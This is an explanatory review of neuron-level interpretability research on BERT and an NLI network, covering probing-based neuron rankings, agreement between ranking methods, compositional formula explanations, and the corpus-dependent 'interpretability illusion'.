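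The Gaussian ranking comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past or present tense, their probe fits a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the activations. It then computes how likely each value is for a new word:

$$p(h \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v), \qquad p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{v'} p(h \mid v')\,p(v')}$$

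Here $h$ is the word's activation vector, $\mu_v$ is the average activation vector for value $v$, $\Sigma_v$ describes how the neurons vary together, and $p(v)$ is how common the value is. To test a subset of neurons, the program keeps only the matching entries of $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$, so the probe needs training only once.

This makes a greedy search practical. The program first picks the neuron that best predicts the property on held-out words, then the neuron that improves the prediction most when added to the first, and so on. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 outputs this way takes 37,175 evaluations (768 + 767 + … + 719), and most other probes would need retraining for each one.

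Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages. About 35 of the 768 outputs of multilingual BERT were enough for a typical grammatical property, and adding more helped little. For fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, about 10 were enough. Two BERT neurons separated most past-tense English words from present-tense ones.

Antverg and Belinkov's own method, Probeless, trains no classifier. It computes the average activation $q_j(z)$ of neuron $j$ on words with each value $z$ of the property and adds up the differences:

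$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

For a property with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations for each value. It scores each neuron separately, while scores from the other two methods also depend on what the other neurons contribute.

### Two correlated neurons

A small invented example shows how correlation can make a probe's weights disagree with a difference of averages. Neuron B tracks the length of a word. Neuron A also rises with length, and is higher by 1 in the past tense:

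| Word | Tense | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| walks | present | 2 | 1 |
| evaporates | present | 6 | 3 |
| walked | past | 3 | 1 |
| evaporated | past | 7 | 3 |

Neuron A averages 4 in the present and 5 in the past, while B averages 2 in both. Probeless therefore gives A a higher score than B, whose difference is zero. But A alone can't separate the tenses, because it is higher on "evaporates" than on "walked". A linear probe can separate them perfectly by computing $A - 2B$, which is 0 for both present-tense words and 1 for both past-tense words. B has twice as much weight as A in this probe, so the probe's ranking puts B first.

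Part of this reversal comes from scale, since A's activations are about twice as spread out as B's. If both neurons were rescaled to the same spread, their weights would be almost equal in size, at about 2.06 and −2.00. B would still rank near the top for the probe and at the bottom for Probeless. If the two neurons were uncorrelated, giving B weight would not improve the probe's predictions of tense.

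Both rankings are reasonable, but they measure different things. B helps a classifier read tense from A, but labelling B a tense neuron would be wrong. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had suspected that weight-based rankings would be sensitive to correlations between neurons, the neurons' variance, and the penalty on the weights.

The same problem occurs in brain imaging, where researchers also train linear classifiers on many correlated signals. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, a study that predicted reaction times from light sensors on the head, warns that a channel can get a strong weight just because it helps remove noise from other channels. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* found that locations with more correlated noise got larger weights, but the average correlation was very weak, at 0.045.

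### Separating the probe from the ranking

Researchers usually test a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons and measuring accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe, so a strong probe trained on badly chosen neurons can score higher than a weak probe trained on the best ones.

To separate them, they tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They used 13 grammatical properties in nine languages and took activations from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, which gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. For each combination, they tested the three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order. They trained each probe on up to 150 of the top neurons in each list.

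In almost half of the 156 cases, all three rankings gave higher accuracy than a random order, which gave higher accuracy than the reversed rankings. In the remaining cases, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In other cases, the Gaussian probe performed so poorly that the linear probe beat it using random or bottom-ranked neurons.

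Antverg and Belinkov explain the Gaussian probe's successes partly by memorisation. On control tasks, it learned the arbitrary tags more easily than the linear probe did. Memorising words is especially useful for parts of speech, because pronouns and other function words occur often and each usually has the same tag. The Gaussian probe fails when few informative neurons have bell-shaped activations, because it fits them badly. Adding neurons can then reduce its accuracy below that of always guessing the most common value.

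Comparing rankings with the same probe is fairer. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets of neurons, but worse on larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's greedy search finds a few very informative neurons but misses good combinations as the set grows, as well as neurons that the Gaussian fits badly. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than the other two.

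Even the comparison between probes depends on how researchers score them. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, compared the linear and Gaussian probes with one that they trained on many random subsets of neurons. The Gaussian probe tended to have the highest accuracy. But on random sets of 250 neurons, the new probe beat it in 99% of cases when the researchers measured mutual information, which they estimated as

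$$\hat I = H(V) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 p(v_n \mid h_n)$$

Here $H(V)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing any activations, and $p(v_n \mid h_n)$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct value for word $n$.

This estimate penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than accuracy does. Suppose past and present tense are equally common, so $H(V)$ is 1 bit. A probe is right and almost certain on 90% of words, but on the other 10% it gives the correct tense a probability of one in a million. Its accuracy is 90%, but its estimated information is about $1 - 0.1 \times 19.9 = -0.99$ bits. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative value comes from the probe's poor calibration, and the neurons may still be informative.

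### Encoded and used information

A neuron encodes a property if its activation helps to predict the property. The model uses this information if changing the activation changes the model's output with respect to that property. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a study of neurons in attention heads, measures the two separately. For encoding, it uses the mutual information between a label and the neuron's activation, sorted into bins as in the work of Kádár and colleagues. For use, it measures an ablation effect:

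$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(y^* \mid x) - \log p(y^* \mid x;\, a_j \leftarrow 0)\big]$$

$\Delta_j$ is how much the log-probability of the correct answer $y^*$ falls when the researchers set the activation $a_j$ of neuron $j$ to zero. The mutual information doesn't involve the model's output, so a neuron can score highly on it and still have no ablation effect.

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons by changing them in one layer, running the remaining layers, and checking which word the model predicted. They counted a change as successful if the predicted word had the same dictionary form but a different value of the property being tested. For tense, for example, they counted a change from "makes" to "made" but not to "prepared". They ran these tests in English, Spanish and French.

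Surprisingly, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, caused no additional errors in most cases. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and". Once 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed, it often produced meaningless punctuation. Zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking sometimes worked better than starting from the top.

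They had much more success with moving the activations towards the average for another value:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the word's current value and $z'$ is the desired one. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 at the bottom of the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless neurons in this way changed 37% of words as intended, with a total error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same neurons changed no words as intended, with an error rate of 1%.

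The table shows the share of words changed as intended in layer 12 at the point where adding neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
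| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

Probeless had the highest share in 19 of the 24 cases (eight combinations of language and property, each at three layers), and the linear ranking had the highest in the other five. The Gaussian ranking never came first, although it had been the best for small sets in the probing tests. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses, but that it also disturbs other information, since it has the highest error rate.

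The results for other models were less one-sided. On XLM-R, another multilingual transformer, Probeless came first in 11 cases and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties. On three models each trained on a single language, Probeless came first in 13 cases, the linear ranking in seven and the Gaussian in two, with two ties.

However, this test favours Probeless. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, which is also what Probeless ranks by. With a coefficient of 8, a neuron whose averages differ by 2.0 moves by 16, while one whose averages differ by 0.2 moves by 1.6. Neuron B in the invented example wouldn't move at all, however much the model relied on it. Probeless may therefore have a larger effect partly because the neurons it selects move further. Moving each set of neurons by the same total distance would give a fairer comparison.

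The Gaussian ranking's poor results are also hard to interpret. The linear ranking beat it in 20 of the 24 cases on multilingual BERT, but the linear ranking usually shares more of its top neurons with Probeless, so it may benefit from the same bias.

There are two further reasons for caution. A coefficient of 8 pushes the top neurons far beyond their usual values, much like the most extreme settings in Bau and colleagues' translation experiments. Antverg and Belinkov also didn't hide any words from the model, so it only had to reproduce a word already in its input. The model might rely on other neurons to predict the tense of a missing verb from context.

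In the ablation test, zeroing hundreds of neurons left the predictions intact even when those neurons were the most informative for a probe, so a neuron can rank high without being necessary for the predictions. This distinction between encoded and used information holds whether or not Probeless is the best method.

### Measuring agreement between methods

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for past tense, and several sets may be equally good. Fan and colleagues therefore compared rankings with each other, assuming that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be important. They tested six methods. Three were linear probes with an L1 penalty (lasso), an L2 penalty (ridge) or both (elastic net). The others were Probeless, the Gaussian ranking and IoU, which scores the overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the words that belong to the concept.

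Their simpler measure, AvgOverlap, takes the top neurons $S_m$ of method $m$ and compares them with those of each other method:

$$o(m,m') = \frac{|S_m \cap S_{m'}|}{|S_m \cup S_{m'}|}, \qquad \mathrm{AvgOverlap}_m = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} o(m,m')$$

Here $M$ is the number of methods. If two lists of 50 neurons have 20 in common, they contain 80 different neurons, so their overlap is 20/80 = 0.25. The second measure, NeuronVote, takes order into account. The top neurons in each of the other methods' lists receive points, with more points for higher ranks. These points determine a consensus list, and the score is the overlap between this list and the list from the method being tested.

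The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12. It also shows the accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier using 30 neurons from each method, averaged over all layers. Fan and colleagues didn't include the elastic net or the Gaussian ranking in that comparison.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
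| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 92% |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 | – |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 93% |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 95% |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 91% |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | – |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 | 81% |

Ridge has the highest accuracy but only moderate agreement with the other methods. Fan and colleagues argue that accuracy favours methods that use a classifier. Accuracy also becomes less informative as the number of neurons grows. With 100 random neurons, the classifier reached 92% accuracy, the same as with the top 30 neurons from Probeless.

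In pairwise comparisons in BERT, Probeless and the elastic net shared up to 66% of their top neurons, the elastic net and lasso up to 64%, and Probeless and lasso up to 55%. The overlaps with Probeless are the most informative, because Probeless trains no classifier, while lasso and the elastic net are nearly the same method. They also suggest that neurons like B in the invented example, which help a probe only in combination with others, don't usually make up most of the top of a linear ranking.

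The rankings agreed less in the last layer. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, the elastic net's NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations between neurons in the last layer. This is plausible, since a probe's weights and a difference of averages can diverge when neurons are correlated.

A more recent comparison found much less agreement. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish human-written text from text written by language models. It made two lists of neurons, one selected with an L1 probe and the other by how well each neuron separated the two kinds of text on its own. The overlap between the lists was only 0.05 to 0.19. Lists of unequal length can't overlap fully, but the overlap was low even for text from GPT-2,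 where the lists were almost equally long. Agreement on parts of speech may therefore not carry over to other concepts.

The Gaussian ranking may have picked relevant neurons despite its low agreement with the other rankings. If ten neurons were near copies of each other and all tracked tense, Probeless would put all ten near the top, while a greedy search would take one and then look for neurons that add new information. Their lists would overlap little, although both had found the information about tense. Skipping near copies could also help explain why the Gaussian ranking did well with small sets in Antverg and Belinkov's probing tests.

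### When methods share a bias

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and raise each other's scores. Their comparison of Probeless with the elastic net, which used 15 different groups of other methods as voters, shows a mild example. The elastic net scored higher in only three groups, all of which included lasso, the method most similar to it. Probeless scored higher in all seven groups without lasso, so its lead doesn't depend on a lobby of L1 probes.

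A new method can also score well simply by resembling an existing one. Fan and colleagues introduced MeanSelect as a test case. It divides the difference between a neuron's average activations by its activation range, much like the selectivity measure of Na and colleagues. MeanSelect agreed well with the other methods and most of all with Probeless, which uses almost the same formula, so including both among the voters would count one idea twice.

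All six methods also use the same activations and the same annotated words, so they share some weaknesses that a more varied set of methods wouldn't remove. If most past-tense verbs in the data end in "ed", every method might give a high rank to a neuron that responds to this ending, and the label "past tense" would still be wrong. Testing the neuron on irregular verbs such as "held", and on words such as "red", would reveal the problem.

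High agreement among the six methods is good evidence that a ranking doesn't depend on the assumptions of one method. But it can't show that the model uses the neurons, because none of the methods takes the model's output into account.

Researchers can give all methods the same intervention test instead of relying on agreement between them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for eight neuron-scoring methods, which it uses to find groups of neurons behind particular outputs. Removing a group must change the model's output by a set amount, and keeping only that group, plus neurons that are always on, must leave the output nearly unchanged. The same tests on groups with shuffled members provide a baseline. Agreement between methods doesn't count towards the result, so methods with a shared bias can't raise each other's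 scores.

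## Logical formulas as labels for neurons in an inference model

IoU, one of the six methods that Fan and colleagues compared, comes from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which labels neurons with logical formulas. Fan and colleagues used IoU only with single concepts, but Mu and Andreas also searched for combinations, such as "the first sentence contains *man* and the second doesn't". Unlike the phrase labels of Na and colleagues, a formula can include words that must be absent. In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Mu and Andreas found many neurons that matched shallow cues, such as the word "nobody". They used some of the formulas to write sentences that the network misjudged.

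### The task and the network

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). For example, the premise "A man is working with flowers" entails "A person is working". It contradicts "Women are working with flowers" if both sentences describe the same scene. It leaves open whether the man owns a shop.

Mu and Andreas trained their network on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs. An LSTM reads each sentence in both directions and turns it into 512 numbers. The network joins the two sets of numbers with their products and differences, for a total of 2,048. These pass through two layers of 1,024 neurons and then an output layer that produces a score for each of the three answers.

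Most earlier work on recurrent networks labelled units that respond to individual words. Mu and Andreas instead labelled the last 1,024 neurons before the output, because word-level units are far from the prediction. Each of these neurons has one activation for a whole pair of sentences.

### From activations to a formula

The method first reduces each activation to yes or no. These neurons never output a negative number, so Mu and Andreas counted a neuron $n$ as active on a pair $x$ if its activation was above zero, and wrote this as $M_n(x) = 1$. A formula $L$ is also either true or false for each pair. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pairs on which the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number on which at least one of these holds:

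$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big(M_n(x) \wedge L(x)\big)}{\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big(M_n(x) \vee L(x)\big)}$$

Take an invented neuron that is active on 12 of 100 pairs:

| Premise has "man" | Hypothesis has "man" | Hypothesis has "eating" | Pairs | Neuron active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 10 | 6 |
| yes | yes | no | 20 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 4 | 3 |
| no | no | no | 66 | 2 |

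The formula "premise has *man*" is true of 30 pairs, and the neuron is active on 7 of them and on 12 pairs in total. The union is 30 + 12 − 7 = 35 pairs, so the IoU is 7/35 = 0.20. Adding "and the hypothesis doesn't have *man*" leaves 10 pairs, with the neuron active on 6 of them, and raises the IoU to 6/16, or about 0.38. Adding "or the hypothesis has *eating*" raises it to 9/17, or about 0.53.

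IoU penalises labels that are too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active only on dogs and cats. Of the candidate labels, only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. Precision or recall alone can't identify "pet" as the best label, because the neuron can be active everywhere a narrow label such as "dog" is true, and a broad label such as "animal" can be true everywhere the neuron is active.

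There are far too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search:

1. The program scores every feature by itself and keeps the ten best.
2. It combines each of these with every feature, using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best results.
3. It repeats the second step up to a maximum length and returns the formula with the highest IoU.

The features cover the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, with separate versions for the premise and the hypothesis. Four more features record whether the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their distinct words. Another operator, NEIGHBORS, replaces a word with the five words closest to it in an existing set of word vectors, so one term in a formula can stand for several words with similar meanings.

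### Scores and formula lengths

Mu and Andreas ran the search on the 10,000 pairs of SNLI's validation set. They restricted the analysis to neurons that were active on at least 500 of them, since many others were almost never active. Their main examples use formulas with up to five features:

| Neuron | Description by Mu and Andreas | IoU | Answer it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | high overlap | 0.118 | entailment |
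| 870 | gender-sensitive | 0.123 | contradiction |
| 133 | couch words in hypothesis | 0.202 | contradiction |
| 15 | "sitting" only in hypothesis | 0.239 | contradiction |
| 39 | "nobody" in hypothesis | 0.465 | contradiction |
| 473 | unclear | 0.586 | entailment |

Neuron 473 has the highest score and the least informative label. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes hypotheses with "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", so it is true of most pairs. A formula true of every pair gets an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the neuron is active. This is 0.12 for the invented neuron, but 0.55 for a neuron active on 55% of pairs. An IoU is therefore hard to judge without the neuron's firing rate, which the paper doesn't give for these examples.

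The paper's appendix lists 25 more neurons in numerical order, without selecting for good results. Some of their labels make sense. For example, neuron 302 has the formula "*for*, *to*, *home*, *after* or *their* in the hypothesis" and favours "neutral". These words often introduce a purpose or relationship that the premise doesn't mention, as in "toddler is walking to his mom". Other labels are long lists of exclusions with no obvious theme.

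Scores kept rising past a length of 30 features. Longer formulas also made the labels more distinct. With one feature, only 39% of the labels belonged to a single neuron, and 17 neurons shared the label "singular noun in the premise". With three features, 86% of the labels were unique, and with ten, all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the neurons are specialised. But two nearly identical neurons could also get different long formulas, because a few sentence pairs can decide which feature comes last.

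### Neuron 870

Mu and Andreas found a formula for neuron 870 that combines five features. It is true whenever the hypothesis contains "dancing". It is also true when the premise lacks "woman" and either the premise contains "man" but the hypothesis doesn't, or the hypothesis contains "eating".

The paper prints two pairs on which the neuron is strongly active. In one, the premise has a man working with flowers and the hypothesis has women doing so, which fits the formula. In the other, the premise has a guy pointing at a giant blackberry and the hypothesis has a woman tearing down a giant display. The neuron is slightly more active on this second pair, at 29.31, but the formula is false because the premise says "guy" instead of "man". The researchers called the neuron "gender-sensitive", which covers both pairs, but the IoU they measured is for the formula.

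How weak is an IoU of 0.123? Let $P$ be the share of the formula's pairs on which the neuron is active, and $R$ the share of the neuron's active pairs for which the formula is true. Then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} - 1$$

For neuron 870, $1/P + 1/R$ is about 9.1, so at least one of $P$ and $R$ is 22% or less. Either the formula misses most of the neuron's activity, or the neuron is inactive on most of the pairs the formula describes, or both.

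The neuron's effect on the output is much clearer because it feeds directly into the output layer. Its weight is 0.040 for contradiction and −0.046 for entailment. At an activation of 29.31, it raises the contradiction score relative to the entailment score by 29.31 × 0.086, or about 2.5. This multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 12, compared with setting the neuron to zero for the same pair. The neuron can therefore strongly affect a prediction even though its formula describes it poorly.

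### Writing sentences to mislead the network

Mu and Andreas also edited sentences by hand to see whether the formulas could predict the network's mistakes. They did this for four other neurons, not for neuron 870:

| Neuron | Edit | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "Nobody but" added to "the ladies are cooking" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 133 | "near a couch" added to a hypothesis about women at a table | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
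| 15 | reaching into a golf hole cut from the premise | contradiction → neutral | contradiction → contradiction |
| 941 | people in the premise moved from a station to a pool | entailment → neutral | entailment → entailment |

Only the edits for neurons 39 and 133 change the network's answer, and both add a word related to the formula. For neurons 15 ("sitting") and 941 ("inside" and "not"), the relevant words were already in the hypothesis. These two edits change the premise so that the original answer becomes wrong, but the network still gives it.

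These edits fit the formulas, but they test the words more than the neurons. Mu and Andreas mention earlier work that found "sleeping" and "nobody" to be the words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI. Someone with that list could have written the "nobody" example without examining any neurons. Adding the word also changes the activations of other neurons, which may have caused the new answer. To isolate neuron 39's effect, one could add "nobody" while holding the neuron at its original activation. If the network still answered "contradiction", other neurons would be enough to produce the mistake.

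Four examples are also too few to estimate a success rate. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) called the examples tantalizing but criticised the lack of large-scale measurements. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas did not check whether their explanations are grounded in the model's behaviour.

Neuron 870 would allow a cleaner test. When the premise describes a man working, changing the hypothesis from "A man is working" to "A person is working" makes the formula true, while the correct answer stays "entailment". If the label is right, this edit should often activate the neuron and make the network less confident in entailment. Repeating the edit on hundreds of pairs, with and without the neuron, would measure how much of the drop in confidence depends on the neuron.

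### Neurons with better formulas and lower accuracy

For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the pairs that activated it. This accuracy tended to be lower for neurons whose formulas had a higher IoU, with a correlation of −0.60 for formulas of up to three features. The correlation was weaker for longer formulas. In an image network, it was positive.

They attribute the result to the simplicity of the features. Inference usually requires more than checking for a few words, so a neuron that a short formula describes well is probably following a shortcut, and the network makes more mistakes when it relies on shortcuts. In this account, a high IoU is a warning sign that a neuron has learned a shortcut.

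The explanation is plausible, but firing rates could produce some of the same correlation. A neuron that is active on most pairs can get a high IoU from a formula that is nearly always true, as neuron 473 probably does. The network's accuracy on those pairs must then be close to its overall accuracy. If rarely active neurons tend to be active on easy pairs, they will have low IoU and high accuracy, whether or not any neuron follows a shortcut. Comparing neurons with similar firing rates would distinguish the two explanations.

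The correlation also does not show that the neurons cause the mistakes. A neuron may simply be active on difficult pairs, and removing it could make the network's answers worse.

### Formulas that fit by chance

Mu and Andreas searched for formulas and scored them on the same 10,000 pairs. The rise in IoU with length is partly guaranteed, because the search can always keep a shorter formula if none of the longer ones scores higher.

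It also takes very little for an extra word to improve the score. Suppose that adding "or the hypothesis has word $w$" makes a formula true of $k$ more pairs, and that the neuron is active on $h$ of them. The intersection grows by $h$ and the union by $k - h$, so the IoU rises whenever

$$\frac{h}{k-h} > \mathrm{IoU}$$

For neuron 870, with an IoU of 0.123, the neuron needs to be active on only about 11% of the new pairs.

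Unrelated words will often meet such a low threshold by chance. For example, a neuron might be active on 5% of pairs and have a formula with an IoU of 0.10. If an unrelated word adds 20 pairs to the formula, the neuron will be active on one of them on average. The IoU rises if it is active on two or more, which happens by chance about 26% of the time. With more than 4,000 features to try at every step, the search will find many such words.

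Each of these gains is tiny, so luck probably doesn't explain the main word in a high-scoring formula, such as "nobody" for neuron 39. It is much more likely to explain the last few terms of a long formula. Searching on half of the pairs and scoring on the other half would show which terms to trust. Running the same search on shuffled activations would show how high an IoU the method reaches by chance.

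*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search may miss the best formula, and that an exhaustive search in the settings of Mu and Andreas would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. A search that always finds the highest IoU would show whether beam search had missed a better formula for a given dataset. But it would also find more formulas that score well by chance, so testing on separate text would be more important.

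### What the yes-or-no mask leaves out

Reducing activations to yes or no treats a value of 0.1 the same as one of 40. For example, neuron 70's formula is true if the hypothesis contains "in", "nobody" or "sitting" and the sentences don't overlap too much, or if the hypothesis contains "cat". The paper prints three sentence pairs for this neuron, with activations between 38 and 40, and all three hypotheses are about people swimming. Someone reading only these pairs would label it a swimming neuron. The formula instead has "in", which also occurs in all three hypotheses and is far more common than "swimming". Each label could be right for a different part of the neuron's activation range.

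La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. This applies to the image experiments, where the mask kept only the top 0.5% of values. In the inference network, the mask includes every activation above zero but does not record how strong each one is. Their method, which groups a neuron's activations into clusters and finds a separate formula for each, would help in both cases. For neuron 70, it might give "swimming" for the highest values and "in" for the lower ones.

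### Concepts missing from the list

A formula can contain only features on the list, so a neuron that responds to anything else is labelled with the closest match available. Neuron 134 is a likely example. In one of the three pairs printed for it, a red hat in the premise becomes a blue hat in the hypothesis. In another, people walking in winter become people running in summer, and in the third, a police officer's motorcycle becomes a unicorn. Each hypothesis replaces details of the premise and keeps much of the rest, but no feature on the list describes a replaced detail. The neuron's formula, which has an IoU of 0.200, instead combines a full stop and a noun in the hypothesis with the absence of "blue" from the premise and of "there" and "outside" from the hypothesis.

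Mu and Andreas acknowledge this limit, and warn against treating the absence of an explanation as proof that the network doesn't represent a concept.

For image networks, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets users choose any concepts and has a model mark them in the images, replacing a fixed list of human annotations. The resulting formulas fit about as well as those from human annotations, with an average IoU of 0.184 against 0.192 for one cluster of activations and 0.117 against 0.115 for another. For text, researchers could similarly have a language model mark every pair in which the hypothesis replaces a detail, then add that mask to the search. The model's errors would carry over into the labels, but researchers could check a sample of its marks by hand.

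Free-form sentences, such as GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, avoid the fixed list. Before those descriptions existed, Mu and Andreas argued that formulas have an advantage over free-form sentences because they refer directly to features of the data and come with an explicit score. Anyone can check whether "*nobody* in the hypothesis" is true of a pair, but to check "gender-sensitive" they first need a rule for deciding which pairs count.

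## How the choice of text changes a neuron's apparent concept

Mu and Andreas found and scored their formulas on a single corpus, and Na and colleagues took each unit's top 10 sentences from the network's training text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested the same neurons on four corpora. They found that a neuron with a clear pattern in one corpus often had a different and equally clear pattern in another. They call this an interpretability illusion because the neuron seems to have a simple meaning when viewed through only one corpus.

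### One neuron with three labels

Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT base without further training. They recorded the last layer's 768 outputs at the special marker that BERT adds to the start of every input, so each neuron had one activation per sentence. Their 624,712 sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset (QNLI), a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

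The paper's main example is neuron 221, for which it prints three of the top sentences from each of three corpora:

| Corpus | What the sentences share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | they ask what a song means | the meaning of "Angel" by Eric Clapton |
| QNLI | they open with an exact date | a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940 |
| Novels | someone takes out an object | a business card pulled from a pocket |

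Someone who saw only the Quora sentences would probably label this a neuron for song meanings. That label would fairly describe the questions that activate it most, but it would not predict the top sentences in the other two corpora.

### What the annotators saw

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which is a weighted sum of all 768 neurons with random weights. The rest were random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were random. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences, and two people judged each set:

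| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators agreed on patterns in the top sentences far more often than on patterns in random sentences, so some of the patterns are clearly real. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a consistent set of top sentences is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role in this layer.

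Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They don't report how often a pattern from one corpus reappeared in another. The number of neurons the average covers is also unclear, because the 25 sets for neurons are divided among the corpora (five are from Quora, for example), which suggests that each neuron was paired with only one corpus.

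### How much carries over between corpora

A separate analysis of word counts comes closer to measuring which patterns hold across corpora. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted four corpora by activation, divided each corpus into five equal groups, and counted each of 915 common tokens in every group. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases. In the real data, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs had a steady trend in any one corpus, but only 1.9% had one in all four.

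The published percentages also show how often a trend kept its direction. Of the pairs with a steady trend in QNLI, this share had a trend in the same direction elsewhere:

| Second corpus | Same trend | Expected if the corpora were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sample | 47% | 15% |
| Quora | 28% | 14% |
| Novels | 26% | 14% |

Trends carry over between corpora more often than chance would predict, so these neurons have some properties that don't depend on the corpus. Trends carry over best between the two Wikipedia corpora, so a second corpus of similar text is a weak check on a label. Quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are" had trends along the most neurons, so the properties that stay constant may have more to do with grammar and style than with topics like songs or wars.

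### Why the patterns change

The first of Bolukbasi and colleagues' three explanations is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using BERT's activations. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in one corpus therefore have little in common with those that do so in another.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them mainly to local clusters, because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction has no meaning. To test this, they compared a histogram of the distances among the top ten sentences with a histogram of the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full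 space. They measured the overlap as an intersection over union, the same kind of score that Mu and Andreas used for formulas. The average was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a statistically significant difference. The result supports a link between the patterns and local clusters, but both averages are so close to zero, on a scale that goes up to 1, that it is weak evidence that the clusters are the main cause.

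A few unusual sentences also rank among the top examples for many neurons. In the Quora corpus, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. A researcher labelling neurons one at a time could easily call dozens of them "song lyrics" because of the same few questions. However, the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these sentences.

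The paper's last explanation is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, and another found 0.56. At least one of the two found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, so a label from a single reader needs particular caution.

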